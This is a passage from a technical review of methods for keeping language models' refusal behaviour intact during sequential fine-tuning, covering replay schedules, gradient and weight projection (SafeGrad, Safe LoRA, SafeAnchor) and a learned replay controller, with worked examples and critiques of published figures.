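A smaller share was enough in a test of mathematical reasoning. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After 60 updates on everyday instructions, the copy trained on repeated solutions had lost 13.1 points more than the other. When 6.25% of each batch (2 examples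 in 32) came from its original solutions, the difference shrank to 1.1 points, within the margin of error.

Such a small amount of replay may have worked because the loss was shallow. After a harsher later stage, five updates on a total of 160 new worked solutions restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Sheikh did not test replay in the harsher stages, where the same model lost at least 36 points more than the other copy, and did not measure refusal. The result shows that a replay share of about 6% can be enough for one skill under mild further training.

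The experiment also suggests that small replay buffers may carry a risk. A third copy worked on the same 579 problems just as often but saw a different correct solution each time, and it was not damaged. Repeating the same texts had therefore made the skill fragile. In the factorial experiment, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained on the same 500 stored examples nine times, so the refusals learned that way might also be fragile once replay stops. Adding a fourth stage without replay would test this. If the refusals did prove fragile, writing several different ones for each stored request would be a simple precaution.

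### Why 10% works in one study and not in another

When safety data made up about a tenth of the training set, it nearly eliminated harmful answers in some experiments but had a much smaller effect in others. The first row below comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the next two from Fang and colleagues' study of self-written replay data, and the last from Guo and colleagues.

| Replayed safety data | Model | Measure | No replay | About 10% replay |
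|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Mistral-7B-Instruct | ASR | 69.6 | 1.0 |
| Own answers, unsafe ones rewritten | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful answers | 6.28 | 0.58 |
| BeaverTails | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful answers | 6.28 | 31.60 |
| BeaverTails | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety score (higher is safer) | 43.6 | 64.8 |

Guo and colleagues mixed 10% BeaverTails data into every stage as a baseline for their own method. With this replay, the model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 82.5 after fine-tuning on medicine, 73.8 after law and 64.8 after code, then to 57.2 and 50.9 after two further stages. Replay cut the loss over the first three stages by almost half. On Mistral, the score fell from 88.7 to 61.2 with replay and to 39.2 without it.

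The amount of replay can't explain the gap between this baseline and the factorial experiment. In both, the model saw roughly 500 safety examples three times per stage.

The way safety was measured explains some of this. The safety score averages refusal, truthfulness and social bias, and replaying refusals might do nothing for the last two. But if refusal had not declined, those two would have had to lose about 80 points between them to bring the average down from 91.4 to 64.8, so refusal itself probably declined. In a separate test with adversarial suffixes (text optimised to break refusal), the model with replay refused only 49.3% of harmful requests, though this was better than the 31.2% without replay.

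The stored answers are the most likely cause. BeaverTails contains harmful answers as well as safe ones, and Guo and colleagues don't say which they used for this baseline. Replaying both kinds would move a model towards an intermediate level of safety. That would make a safe model less safe, as in Fang and colleagues' test, and a badly eroded one safer, as here. It would not explain why the score kept falling at every stage, so the replay must also have been too weak to stop the erosion. Repeating the medicine, law and code sequence with WildJailbreak refusals, and reporting the refusal rate on its own, would show how much of the result depends on the replay data.

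### Dividing replay by loss

Even with good answers in the buffer, a fixed replay share gives as much replay to a skill the model has kept as to one it is losing. Adaptive rules are meant to direct replay where it is needed. Shihab and colleagues compared four such rules on the same sequences.

| Rule | What it measures | Safety score | Final forgetting | New-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
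| Random replay, 30% | Nothing | 75.4 | 15.9 | 67.0 |
| Proportional | Current loss | 78.1 | 13.9 | 68.0 |
| Loss-slope | Rise in loss | 79.4 | 12.8 | 68.7 |
| Gradient conflict | Direction of gradients | 78.6 | 13.4 | 67.9 |
| InsCL | Similarity of instructions | 80.0 | 12.1 | 68.5 |

All four rules did better than a fixed 30% on every measure. The differences among them are too small to rank them, given only three seeds and the arithmetical discrepancies in this paper's results described in the first section. The description of the rules also doesn't give the total amount of replay each used, so some of their lead over random replay may come from the amount rather than from how they divided it.

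Proportional replay uses the current loss ℓᵢ on a small validation set for each earlier task i. The probability of replaying the task is

wᵢ = ℓᵢ / Σⱼ ℓⱼ.

The rule's weakness is that some tasks always have a high loss. There are many good ways to continue a story but few ways to finish a line of code, so a model's loss on creative writing is high. The rule would keep replaying stories even when the model has forgotten nothing.

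Loss-slope replay uses the change in loss since an earlier check. It first rescales each task's loss by subtracting the task's running average and dividing by its usual variation. If Δᵢ is the change in the rescaled loss, then

wᵢ = max(0, Δᵢ) / Σⱼ max(0, Δⱼ).

A task with a high but steady loss no longer gets replay. However, this also excludes tasks that the model forgot some time ago, which still need it. Small validation sets are noisy, so some replay will go to tasks whose loss rose by chance. If no loss is rising, the formula gives 0/0, so the developer needs a default.

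### Conflicting gradients and similar instructions

Gradient-conflict replay tries to predict forgetting before it shows up in the loss. Suppose g is the gradient of the loss on the new task and gᵢ the gradient on an earlier one. A training step changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate, so the earlier task's loss changes by approximately

−η (gᵢ · g).

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, gᵢ · g is negative and the loss rises. For example, the loss rises by about 0.06 when g = (1, 0), gᵢ = (−0.6, 0.8) and η = 0.1. Shihab and colleagues choose tasks by negative cosine similarity, −(gᵢ · g) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g‖), so the tasks whose gradients most oppose g get the most replay.

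The cosine between gradients ignores their lengths, so a tiny conflict can count as much as a large one. The prediction also holds only for a small step from the current weights. A task the model has forgotten may no longer conflict with the new one. Calculating a gradient for every earlier task also takes more compute than calculating a loss.

InsCL chooses which old data to replay based on how similar the tasks' instructions are. This could help when two tasks use related skills and their instructions reflect this. But the instructions don't change as the model trains, so they can't show what a given model has forgotten. Two models with very different levels of refusal could get the same replay. Similar wording can also hide a difference that matters for safety, as in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person.

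### A schedule based on human memory

Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, borrow from research on human memory, where each review of a fact slows down later forgetting. They give each stored example a memory strength m between 0 and 1, which shrinks at every step:

m ← m · exp(−(α + γφ(ℓ))/S).

Here α is a basic rate of forgetting, φ(ℓ) increases with the example's loss, γ sets how much the loss matters, and S is the example's stability. Replaying an example resets its memory strength, m, to 1 and raises S. Suppose α + γφ(ℓ) is 0.2. With S = 1, m falls from 1 to 0.45 in four steps. If a replay then doubles S, m falls only to 0.67 in the next four.

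The method then makes three decisions:

- **When to replay.** Each interval between replays is longer than the last: the next interval is the current one times 1 + ηe^(−ρk), where k counts the intervals so far. With η = ρ = 0.5, intervals might run 100, 130, 154 and 172 steps.
- **How much to replay.** The share at step t is λ₀e^(−βt) + λ_min. With λ₀ = 20% and λ_min = 5%, it starts at 25% and sinks towards 5%.
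- **Which examples to replay.** The chance of drawing an example is proportional to m^(−ζ). With ζ = 1, an example with a memory strength of 0.25 comes up twice as often as one at 0.5.

The paper also gives a different formula for the last decision, based on 1 − m and the time since the last review, so anyone reproducing the method should check the code.

In the main test, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. With the full method, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than with fixed replay, and 0.8 to 1.2 points higher than with the better of two simpler triggers. Those triggers start replay when the loss becomes unstable or when accuracy drops. Training without replay ended only 1.9 to 2.4 points behind the full method, so there was little for replay to repair. The benchmarks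 test knowledge and mathematics and do not measure refusal.

The main weakness is that m is based on assumed, not measured, forgetting. Memory strength falls between reviews even if the model still answers perfectly. The loss can speed up or slow the decay, but the intervals widen and the replay share shrinks depending only on elapsed time. If a new task suddenly damaged refusal late in training, it would do so when replay was weakest.

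### Loss relative to the original model

Replay on Demand, the method from Thede and colleagues, measures how much worse the model has become on each stored text. It scores an old text by

current model's loss − original model's loss,

which is zero if nothing has changed. It scores a new text by

current model's loss − specialist's loss,

where the specialist is a copy that has trained only on the new material. The first difference estimates what the model has forgotten and the second what it still has to learn. For a batch of k texts, the method scores 2k candidates, half old and half new, and trains on the k with the highest scores. Nobody sets a replay share.

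Suppose the batch holds four texts. Early in training, the new texts might score 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05, and the old texts 0.20, 0.08, 0.00 and −0.02. The top four include one old text, so the replay share is 25%. Later, the new texts score 0.15, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 because the model has learned most of them, while the old texts score 0.25, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.00. The top four now include two old texts, so the replay share rises to 50%.

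Thede and colleagues tested this in continued pretraining, where a base model is trained on large amounts of plain text, here either legal documents or German text. Replay made up almost none of each batch at first and 19% to 32% towards the end. On legal text, a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model learned the new material as well as it did with a fixed 10% replay share, and its average score on general tests fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. On German text, the method replayed the most vulnerable kinds of text at up to 2.1 times their share of the buffer.

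This paper also has the best evidence that timing matters. In a control experiment, the researchers fixed the replay share at their method's average but still chose the highest-scoring texts within the old and new data. The model learned less and forgot more than when the share could vary.

Replay on Demand raises the share of replayed data during training, while MSSR lowers it. Raising it looks safer for preserving refusal, because a model has forgotten nothing when fine-tuning begins, and most of the safety loss came late in the weight drift experiments described earlier. But neither method's experiments measured refusal, and a single long pretraining run differs from a sequence of short tasks. Without its method of choosing examples, MSSR's schedule beat fixed replay by only 0.2 to 1.5 points.

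The method requires a full extra training run for the specialist, and every update requires an additional pass over twice as many texts as the model trains on. Thede and colleagues ran each condition once, so small differences may be chance. The scoring treats a given increase in loss as equally important wherever it occurs. A developer who cared more about refusals than about spelling would have to multiply the scores for refusals by a larger weight, which brings back a setting to tune.

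When a model is fine-tuned on a sequence of tasks, the original model is also the wrong reference for the tasks learned along the way. If the original could not draft contracts, the current model could forget most of what it had learned about them and still have a lower loss on that task than the original. The developer would need to save the model after each stage and compare the current model's loss on each task with that of the version saved just after learning it.

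### Three mixtures from the same losses

Different rules can produce completely different replay mixtures. Suppose a chat model could write stories, write code and refuse harmful requests before fine-tuning on contracts began. Midway through, its validation losses (invented for this example) are:

| Ability | Original model | Last check | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 2.05 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
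| Code | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Refusals | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The next table shows how each rule divides the replay. For simplicity, all three losses in the example usually vary by the same amount, so rescaling them changes nothing. Replay on Demand ranks individual texts, but the table applies its idea to whole tasks, giving each a share of the replay in proportion to its increase in loss.

| Rule | Calculation | Writing | Code | Refusals |
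|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2.10 : 0.90 : 0.60 | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| Loss-slope | 0 : 0.06 : 0.02 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Increase over the original model | 0.05 : 0.05 : 0.40 | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Suppose the buffer supplies 300 examples before the next check. Proportional replay gives refusals the smallest share, 50 examples, because their loss is still the lowest even though it has tripled. Loss-slope replay gives refusals 75 and favours code, because most of the damage to refusals happened before the last check. Only the comparison with the original model gives refusals the largest share, 240 examples.

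### What validation loss can miss

Rules based on loss can respond only to losses on data that a developer thought to collect. If the validation set has no harmful requests, a model could stop refusing them without affecting the mixture. Even a set with plainly worded harmful requests may miss a growing weakness to role-play or to requests spread over several turns. For example, when Shihab and colleagues removed safety from their learned controller's training objective, the safety score fell by 7.4 points, while final forgetting rose by only 0.7.

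Including refusals in the validation set doesn't fully solve the problem, because the loss is averaged over every token of an answer. Suppose a stored refusal has 100 tokens, and the probability of its first token falls from 95% to 30%. The model will now usually begin some other way, perhaps by complying. But if the loss on the other 99 tokens stays the same, the average rises by only ln(0.95/0.30)/100, or about 0.012. The loss on those tokens may well not change, because it is calculated with the earlier part of the refusal already in place. Qi and colleagues found that even a base model continues a refusal when given its opening.

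A harmless change of style can outweigh this. If every token of a stored story becomes 3% less likely, the loss on writing rises by 0.030. A rule based on the increase in loss would then replay stories more than twice as often as refusals. The signal is even weaker in Replay on Demand, which averages the loss over blocks of 4,096 tokens, so the same change to one opening token would raise a block's loss by about 0.0003.

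Loss can also fall while abilities fade. Thede and colleagues met this problem with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, whose original pretraining data are not public. They used NVIDIA's pretraining data as a substitute. On German with the 9-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Method | Increase in loss on general text | Average drop on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.419 | 10.8 |
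| Replay on Demand | 0.028 | 6.1 |
| Fixed replay, 32% | 0.019 | 3.9 |

Replay on Demand prevented 93% of the increase in loss but only 44% of the drop in test scores. Reasoning and mathematics accounted for much of the remaining drop. The fixed share of replay did better on both measures, though the model learned German slightly less well.

Thede and colleagues explain that a model has nearly finished learning from its own pretraining data, so almost any drift raises its loss on that data. If someone else's data is used as a substitute, the model still has more to learn from it, so further training can lower the loss by teaching the model the substitute's content and style. This can hide the forgetting of older abilities.

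The same could happen with refusals, because few developers have a chat model's original safety data. If the validation set contains another dataset's refusals, the loss may fall as the model picks up their wording, even if it complies with more harmful requests outside the set. The loss may also rise because the model words its refusals differently, even though it is no less safe. A model that begins to refuse everything will have a low loss on stored refusals, so the validation set also needs harmless requests with helpful answers.

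As a possible improvement, Thede and colleagues suggest scoring old texts by the KL divergence between the original and current models' full predictions, instead of comparing their losses. This score is zero only when the predictions agree, and it is never negative, even after the model learns an unfamiliar dataset. They did not test it because it requires storing or recomputing the original model's predictions for every token. For refusals, a developer could compare only the first few tokens, which would reduce the storage or computation needed and keep the rest of the answer from diluting the signal.

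Even that measures the model's predictions on chosen texts rather than its behaviour. The most direct check is to measure ASR and over-refusal on new prompts. Generating and judging whole answers takes much longer than computing a loss, so a developer could use the loss to adjust the mixture every 50 steps and measure ASR and over-refusal only a few times per stage.

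## Limiting the weight update, with and without replay

Replay trains the same weights on both old and new examples. The main alternative is to restrict the weight changes so that training on a new task can't change the model in directions that matter for refusal. Most such methods use projection, which splits a weight change into two parts at right angles and discards one. A developer can project every gradient during training or the finished update afterwards. Some versions need no safety examples, but the ones with the best reported results use them, so in practice projection and replay overlap.

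### Removing conflict from a gradient

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute two gradients at every step: g for the new task and s for a small set of safety examples. As in gradient-conflict replay, a negative g · s signals a conflict, and SafeGrad then replaces g with

g′ = g − ((g · s)/‖s‖²) s

and trains on g′ + ρs, where ρ is a weight normally set to 1. If g · s is not negative, g stays as it is.

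Suppose a model has only two weights, with g = (1, −2) and s = (1, 1). Then g · s = −1 and ‖s‖² = 2, so g′ = (1, −2) + ½(1, 1) = (1.5, −1.5). The table shows the approximate effect of one step at a learning rate of 0.1.

| What the step uses | Gradient | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | (1, −2) | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Task, projected | (1.5, −1.5) | −0.45 | 0 |
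| Task and safety, no projection | (2, −1) | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Task and safety, projected | (2.5, −0.5) | −0.35 | −0.20 |

The third row shows ordinary replay, which also lowers the safety loss here. Projection matters more when the task gradient g is large. If g were ten times as long, replay without projection would raise the safety loss by 0.80, while SafeGrad would still lower it by 0.20.

This guarantee holds only for small steps that follow the gradient exactly. Yi and colleagues train with AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. If AdamW halved the first number in (1.5, −1.5), the result would be (0.75, −1.5), which conflicts with s again.

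SafeGrad's safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on the safety examples, so the method includes distillation replay. At ρ = 1, the safety loss has the same nominal weight as the task loss, equivalent to a replay share of 50%.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples of film-review sentiment, replacing 5% to 25% of them with harmful requests and answers. On average, the unprotected model gave harmful answers to 49.4% of test requests. This fell to 22.8% with SafeInstr, the earlier form of supervised replay, and to 4.0% with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the film reviews was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% without protection.

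The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from projection, because SafeInstr also differed in weight and loss. It mixed 100 safety examples into the 1,000, which gave them about a tenth of the task's weight, and it trained on stored answers. The type of loss alone makes a large difference. With only ten safety examples, SafeGrad gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the KL loss and 31.5% of the time with stored refusals. Alssum and colleagues' distillation replay also withstood 30% poisoned data without projection. Running SafeGrad with the same loss and weight but no projection would show how much projection contributes.

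### Does harmless data conflict with safety?

All those runs included harmful examples. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 between g and s on purely harmless data, so there was no overall conflict to remove. The cosine fell to −0.16 when all the data were harmful. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports instead that gradients from harmless tasks such as mathematics and code do conflict with safety gradients. It finds that safety gradients lie mostly in a few directions, while task gradients spread over many more.

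The time of measurement could explain the disagreement. Like the distillation loss described earlier, the KL loss has no gradient when training starts. Once the weights have moved by δ, its gradient is approximately Fδ, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) describes how sharply the model's predictions on the safety examples change as the weights move. If the task has moved the weights by −cg, where c is positive, then s ≈ −cFg and

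g · s ≈ −c gᵀFg.

This can never be positive, because gᵀFg is never negative. A task that keeps moving the weights in a direction that affects refusals will therefore conflict with the KL loss, even if its data are harmless and the first step showed no conflict. This is only a rough argument, because real gradients change direction during training. Tracking the cosine through one run on harmless data, with both kinds of safety loss, would test it.

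### Projecting a finished update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, need no safety examples and no extra training, but they do need the weights of both the chat model and its base model. For each weight matrix, they subtract the base weights from the chat weights to get V, the change made by chat and safety training. After ordinary LoRA training has produced an update ΔW, they calculate CΔW, where

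C = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If the cosine between ΔW and CΔW is below a threshold, CΔW replaces ΔW. The idea is to keep changes that resemble the original safety training and discard the rest.

Safe LoRA worked well on harmless data in Hsu and colleagues' tests. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 86.7% of harmful requests without Safe LoRA and 6.7% with it. After training on dialogue summaries, the rates were 9.7% and 3.9%. In the dialogue test, Safe LoRA changed only about 11% of the layers, and the model's summaries were as good as without it, even though the original model had been poor at summarizing.

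The formula suggests a simpler explanation for these results: C may mostly shrink the update. The true projection would be V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which Hsu and colleagues replaced with C to save time. If V is square and invertible, the true projection changes nothing, but C still does. For example, if V is a 2-by-2 matrix with 0.4 and 0.3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then ‖V‖ = 0.5 and C has 0.32 and 0.18 on its diagonal. An update of (1, 1) becomes (0.32, 0.18). In a real matrix, V's size is spread over thousands of directions, so the shrinkage can be much stronger. (The paper reports that the true projection also restored safety, so V may not have been invertible in practice, or the computed inverse may have been inaccurate.)

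Another of their tests fits this explanation. They trained the same model on 100 harmful examples and applied C to every layer. The resulting model had a harmfulness score of 1.055 and a chat-quality score of 6.34, almost the same as the original's 1.058 and 6.31. Deleting the selected updates instead of multiplying them by C would show whether the direction of V matters.

### Safe LoRA after three stages

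Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA, with a threshold of 0.5, to the unprotected updates from three of their task orders. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but over-refusal on the hard OR-Bench prompts rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Both rates moved slightly more than halfway back to the original model's 5.8% and 72.4%, as one would expect if Safe LoRA had undone part of the training and so restored some of the original model's over-refusal.

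On Mistral, the same threshold gave an average ASR of 72.4%, slightly worse than the 69.6% without protection. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then varied the threshold in one task order:

| Threshold | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.5 |
| 0.3 | 72.9 |
| 0.5 | 77.5 |
| 1.0 | 50.4 |
| Original model | 52.1 |

A cosine can't exceed 1, so a threshold of 1.0 replaces every update. The resulting ASR was close to the original model's, which again suggests that the method had undone most of the training. The researchers didn't measure task scores, so this test doesn't show whether the model could still do the three tasks.

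The test was also somewhat unfavourable to Safe LoRA because the researchers projected the updates only after all three stages, so each later update had been trained on top of unprojected ones. Guo and colleagues instead applied Safe LoRA after every stage of their medicine, law and code sequence. Mistral's safety score was then 57.6, compared with 39.2 without protection, but its average task score was 4.9 points lower.

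### Whether safety has directions of its own

Projection can protect refusal without harming the new task only if the two depend on different directions in the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. They took the main directions of the weight change from a base model to its chat version, or to a version trained only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful data, and removed the part of the finished update along those directions.

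Harmfulness fell, but so did the mathematics score. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as quickly and lowered the mathematics score less. In a separate test, keeping only the main directions strengthened whatever the model had just learnt, whether mathematics or harmful answers. The main directions seem to strongly affect behaviour in general, with no special connection to safety.

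This is direct evidence against the reasoning behind Safe LoRA, which relies on the same difference between chat and base weights. It is weaker evidence against methods that project gradients during training. Removing part of a finished update also removes the skill in that part, but a model whose gradients are restricted from the start may learn the task in other directions. SafeAnchor depends on this possibility, and it also finds its directions differently.

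### SafeAnchor step by step

Guo and colleagues combine gradient projection with two forms of replay:

1. **Find the safety subspace.** They take 500 examples from BeaverTails, including harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. For each example i, they calculate the gradient gᵢ of the log-probability of the stored answer. The Fisher information is then estimated as F = (1/500) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ. Its main directions are those in which a small weight change affects these answers most. SafeAnchor keeps enough of them to account for 90% of the total.
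2. **Project the task gradient.** During training, the method removes the part of the task gradient that lies in the safety subspace. In layers where F is small, it puts some of that part back so that the model can learn more easily.
3. **Anchor the outputs.** A small additional loss penalises KL divergence from the previous stage's model on safety examples. Its gradient bypasses the projection.
4. **Test after each stage.** The model answers 200 HarmBench requests, and Meta's moderation model Llama Guard judges the answers.
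5. **Repair if necessary.** If the refusal rate is below 95% of the original model's, the model trains for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety examples and current task data. If that isn't enough, it gets up to 200 more.
6. **Update the subspace.** The method recomputes the safety directions on the new model and merges them with the old ones.

Suppose the only two safety examples have gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). Then F has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first direction accounts for 90% of the total and forms the safety subspace. SafeAnchor changes a task gradient of (2, 5) to (0, 5). SafeGrad would make this change only if the task gradient opposed the safety gradient, whereas SafeAnchor makes it whether or not they conflict, because gᵢgᵢᵀ is the same for gᵢ and −gᵢ.

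In each of the Llama-2-7B-Chat matrices that Guo and colleagues examined most closely, about eight of 131,072 directions reached the 90% level. Removing so few should leave plenty of room to learn a new task.

The algorithm starts a new LoRA update for each task, and LoRA normally fills the matrix A with random numbers. A given direction in B then changes the model differently in each update, so safety directions found for one update needn't apply to the next. Yet the reported directions for successive stages are very similar, with average cosines of 0.87 to 0.91. The code may reuse the same starting values for A or keep training one update, and this needs checking before anyone reuses the method.

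### Comparison and ablation

The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on medicine, law and code, averaged over five seeds. The last column gives refusals of harmful requests with adversarial suffixes.

| Method | Safety score | Task score | Refusals under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 43.6 | 62.7 | 31.2 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | 44.7 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 | 54.6 |
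| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 78.4 |

The original model's safety score was 91.4. Basic replay, which mixed in 10% safety data, gave a safety score of 64.8 and a task score of 60.9. SafeGrad was only slightly safer and learned the tasks less well. SafeAnchor did much better than both, and on Mistral it led SafeGrad by a similar margin (82.6 to 63.8). SafeAnchor slowed the loss of safety but didn't stop it, and after two more stages, finance and science, the Llama model's safety score had fallen to 81.6.

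Guo and colleagues also added the components one at a time:

| Components | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Full projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Relaxed projection and output anchor | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| All of these, with testing and corrective replay | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Projection provides nearly all of the gain. Relaxing it raised the safety score by 2.8 points, which is odd because doing so lets task updates back into the safety subspace. Full projection may also have blocked some weight changes that would have helped refusal.

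Corrective replay added only 1.5 points, but this is a poor measure of replay's general value. It came last, when projection had already left little to repair, and it ran after only 3 of the 15 stages across the five seeds. In those cases it raised the average refusal rate from 86.2% to 88.9%. The output anchor, which contributed 1.3 points, is also a form of distillation replay.

In the two runs that needed repair after the code stage, extending the repair from 200 to 800 steps raised the refusal rate only from 88.9% to 89.2%, while the loss in task score grew from 0.3 to 1.4 points. The projection might be limiting the repair. Guo and colleagues use projected gradients during corrective replay, but don't specify whether the safety examples are exempt from projection. If they aren't, the projection would remove most of the gradient that restores refusals, because those examples define the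 subspace.

### Gaps in the SafeAnchor results

SafeAnchor's main safety score leaves out over-refusal. The method scored slightly higher than the unprotected model on chat quality (6.21 against 6.08), but ordinary chat questions seldom resemble harmful requests, so this score could miss over-refusal. The factorial experiment showed that task scores can also stay normal when a model over-refuses heavily, so SafeAnchor could have this problem without these tables showing it.

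The task scores are also suspect. SafeAnchor's average over medicine, law and code is 61.4 ± 0.5 after training on each of the three, and the unprotected model's is 62.7 ± 0.6 each time. These averages should change as the model learns each subject. The final scores were probably copied into the earlier columns, so the table can't show how well the model learned each task or how much it later forgot.

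The repair threshold gives another reason to doubt the safety score. Guo and colleagues set the threshold at 95% of 91.4, or 86.8, and say that every repair succeeded. Every run should therefore have finished the code stage at 86.8 or higher on the repair test, but the reported average is 85.2. The repair test and the reported average must use different measures, even though both start at 91.4.

Independent tests would help more than further analysis of these numbers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado discuss SafeAnchor, but they tested only one projection method, Safe LoRA.

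### Which method suits which situation

Replay is the better choice when a developer has safety examples with good answers, or can generate them, and wants the model to become safer than it was. Projection on its own mainly preserves existing behaviour. On Mistral, even the strictest Safe LoRA setting only brought ASR back to about its original level, whereas supervised replay brought it far below that but caused many needless refusals.

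Safe LoRA suits someone who has only a finished LoRA update and both sets of original weights. They would have to test the new skill as well as refusal, since the method may remove both. Weight averaging limits how far the weights move in every direction. It needs no safety data or safety subspace, but it has to run during training.

Projection during training makes the most sense when safety examples are scarce. SafeGrad worked about as well with 20 examples as with 200, and SafeAnchor still scored 83.1 when it used 100 examples instead of 500. But the small set has to represent the behaviour the developer wants to keep, as do the validation sets used to steer replay.

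A developer could check whether the subspace is specific to safety by computing a second subspace from ordinary instructions and answers. If projecting away those directions preserved refusal equally well, the method would be protecting the model's behaviour in general and might not need safety data. The most useful comparison with replay would run SafeAnchor on the code, German and science sequences and measure ASR, over-refusal and task scores after every stage.

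## A replay controller trained on a small model

The adaptive replay rules described earlier use a formula chosen in advance to turn a measurement, such as a rise in loss, into a replay mixture. Shihab and colleagues propose ProxyMix, which replaces the formula with a small neural network called the replay controller. They train the controller by reinforcement learning on a proxy model with 410 million parameters, then use it to set the mixture while they fine-tune a target model with 7 or 8 billion. In reinforcement learning, a program makes decisions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the decisions that earned higher rewards.

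### Why the trials need a small model

The effects of a replay decision may not appear until several tasks later, so one trial of a controller is a complete run through the task sequence. ProxyMix uses 200 such trials, or episodes. For a sequence of four tasks, producing one controller therefore takes 800 stages of fine-tuning. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this would take far more compute than the fine-tuning the developer wanted to do.

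The idea of working out a data mixture on a small model comes from pretraining. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, chose how much text to take from each of 22 sources, such as Wikipedia, computer code and web pages. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size, giving more weight to sources on which its loss is furthest above the reference model's.
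3. Average the weights over the whole proxy run, and train the large model on that fixed mixture.

In the second step, each update multiplies a source's weight by exp(e), where e is the proxy's excess loss on that source, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Two sources with equal weights and excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1 would move to about 55% and 45%. A high excess loss means the proxy has not yet learned something that the reference model was able to learn.

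Using proxy models with 280 million parameters, DoReMi raised the share of one large web collection from 11% to 61%. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture scored 6.5 points higher on question-answering and similar tests than one trained on the default mixture. The two small runs took 8% of the compute needed for the large one. With a proxy of 1 billion parameters, DoReMi gave more weight to a different web collection and the large model improved less, which Xie and colleagues attribute to their optimiser working poorly at that size.

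DoReMi's mixture stays fixed throughout the large run, so it can't respond if the model starts to lose its refusals halfway through. Two later pretraining methods let the mixture change. *AC-ODM* (Ma, Dang and Liao, 2025) trained a controller on a proxy model with 160 or 410 million parameters, then used it to set the mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model, which needed about 70% fewer steps to match an earlier adaptive method. *Data Mixing Agent* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained small proxies on 384 randomly generated series of mixtures, trained a controller on the records of those runs, and used it to set the mixture for 3-billion-parameter models.

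Data Mixing Agent moved a changing controller from a small model to a larger one before ProxyMix did, although Shihab and colleagues list it as using no proxy. ProxyMix is new in applying the approach to a sequence of fine-tuning tasks and in including safety in the reward.

### The controller's input

Every 50 training steps, ProxyMix measures the validation loss on the current task and on each earlier one. It normalizes each loss ℓ by that task's own history, as the loss-slope rule does:

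ℓ̃ = (ℓ − μ) / √(v + ε),

where μ and v are the running mean and variance of the task's loss, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the proxy's loss on code has averaged 2.00 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and is now 2.20. The target's loss has averaged 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and is now 1.10. Both normalized losses are 2, so the controller can respond to both models in the same way.

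The full input, called the state, has four parts:

- the normalized loss for each task
- the change in each normalized loss since the previous check
- a marker for the current task's position in the sequence
- the fraction of the current task's training already completed

For a sequence of four tasks, this makes 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 13 numbers. Tasks the model hasn't reached yet have zeros in place of their losses.

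Normalization also makes lasting damage look smaller over time. Suppose the loss on refusals is 0.20 for ten checks, then jumps to 0.60 and stays there. If the running mean and variance weigh all checks equally, including the latest, the normalized loss is 3.2 at the first check after the jump. It falls to 1.0 after ten checks at the new level and 0.58 after thirty, although the model hasn't recovered. Unlike the loss-slope rule, ProxyMix keeps some trace of the old level, but how long the trace lasts depends on how quickly the running averages adapt, which Shihab and colleagues don't specify.

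### From input to mixture

The controller is a network with 256 hidden units. It produces one logit aᵢ per task, and a masked softmax turns the logits into shares of the training data:

wᵢ = mᵢ exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ mⱼ exp(aⱼ).

The mask mᵢ is 1 for the current task and all earlier ones, and 0 for later ones.

Suppose a model has learned safety and code, is now learning creative writing, and will later learn mathematics. The controller's logits (invented for this example) are 0.5 for safety, −0.5 for code and 1.0 for writing.

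| Task | Logit a | exp(a) | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.5 | 1.65 | 33% |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.61 | 12% |
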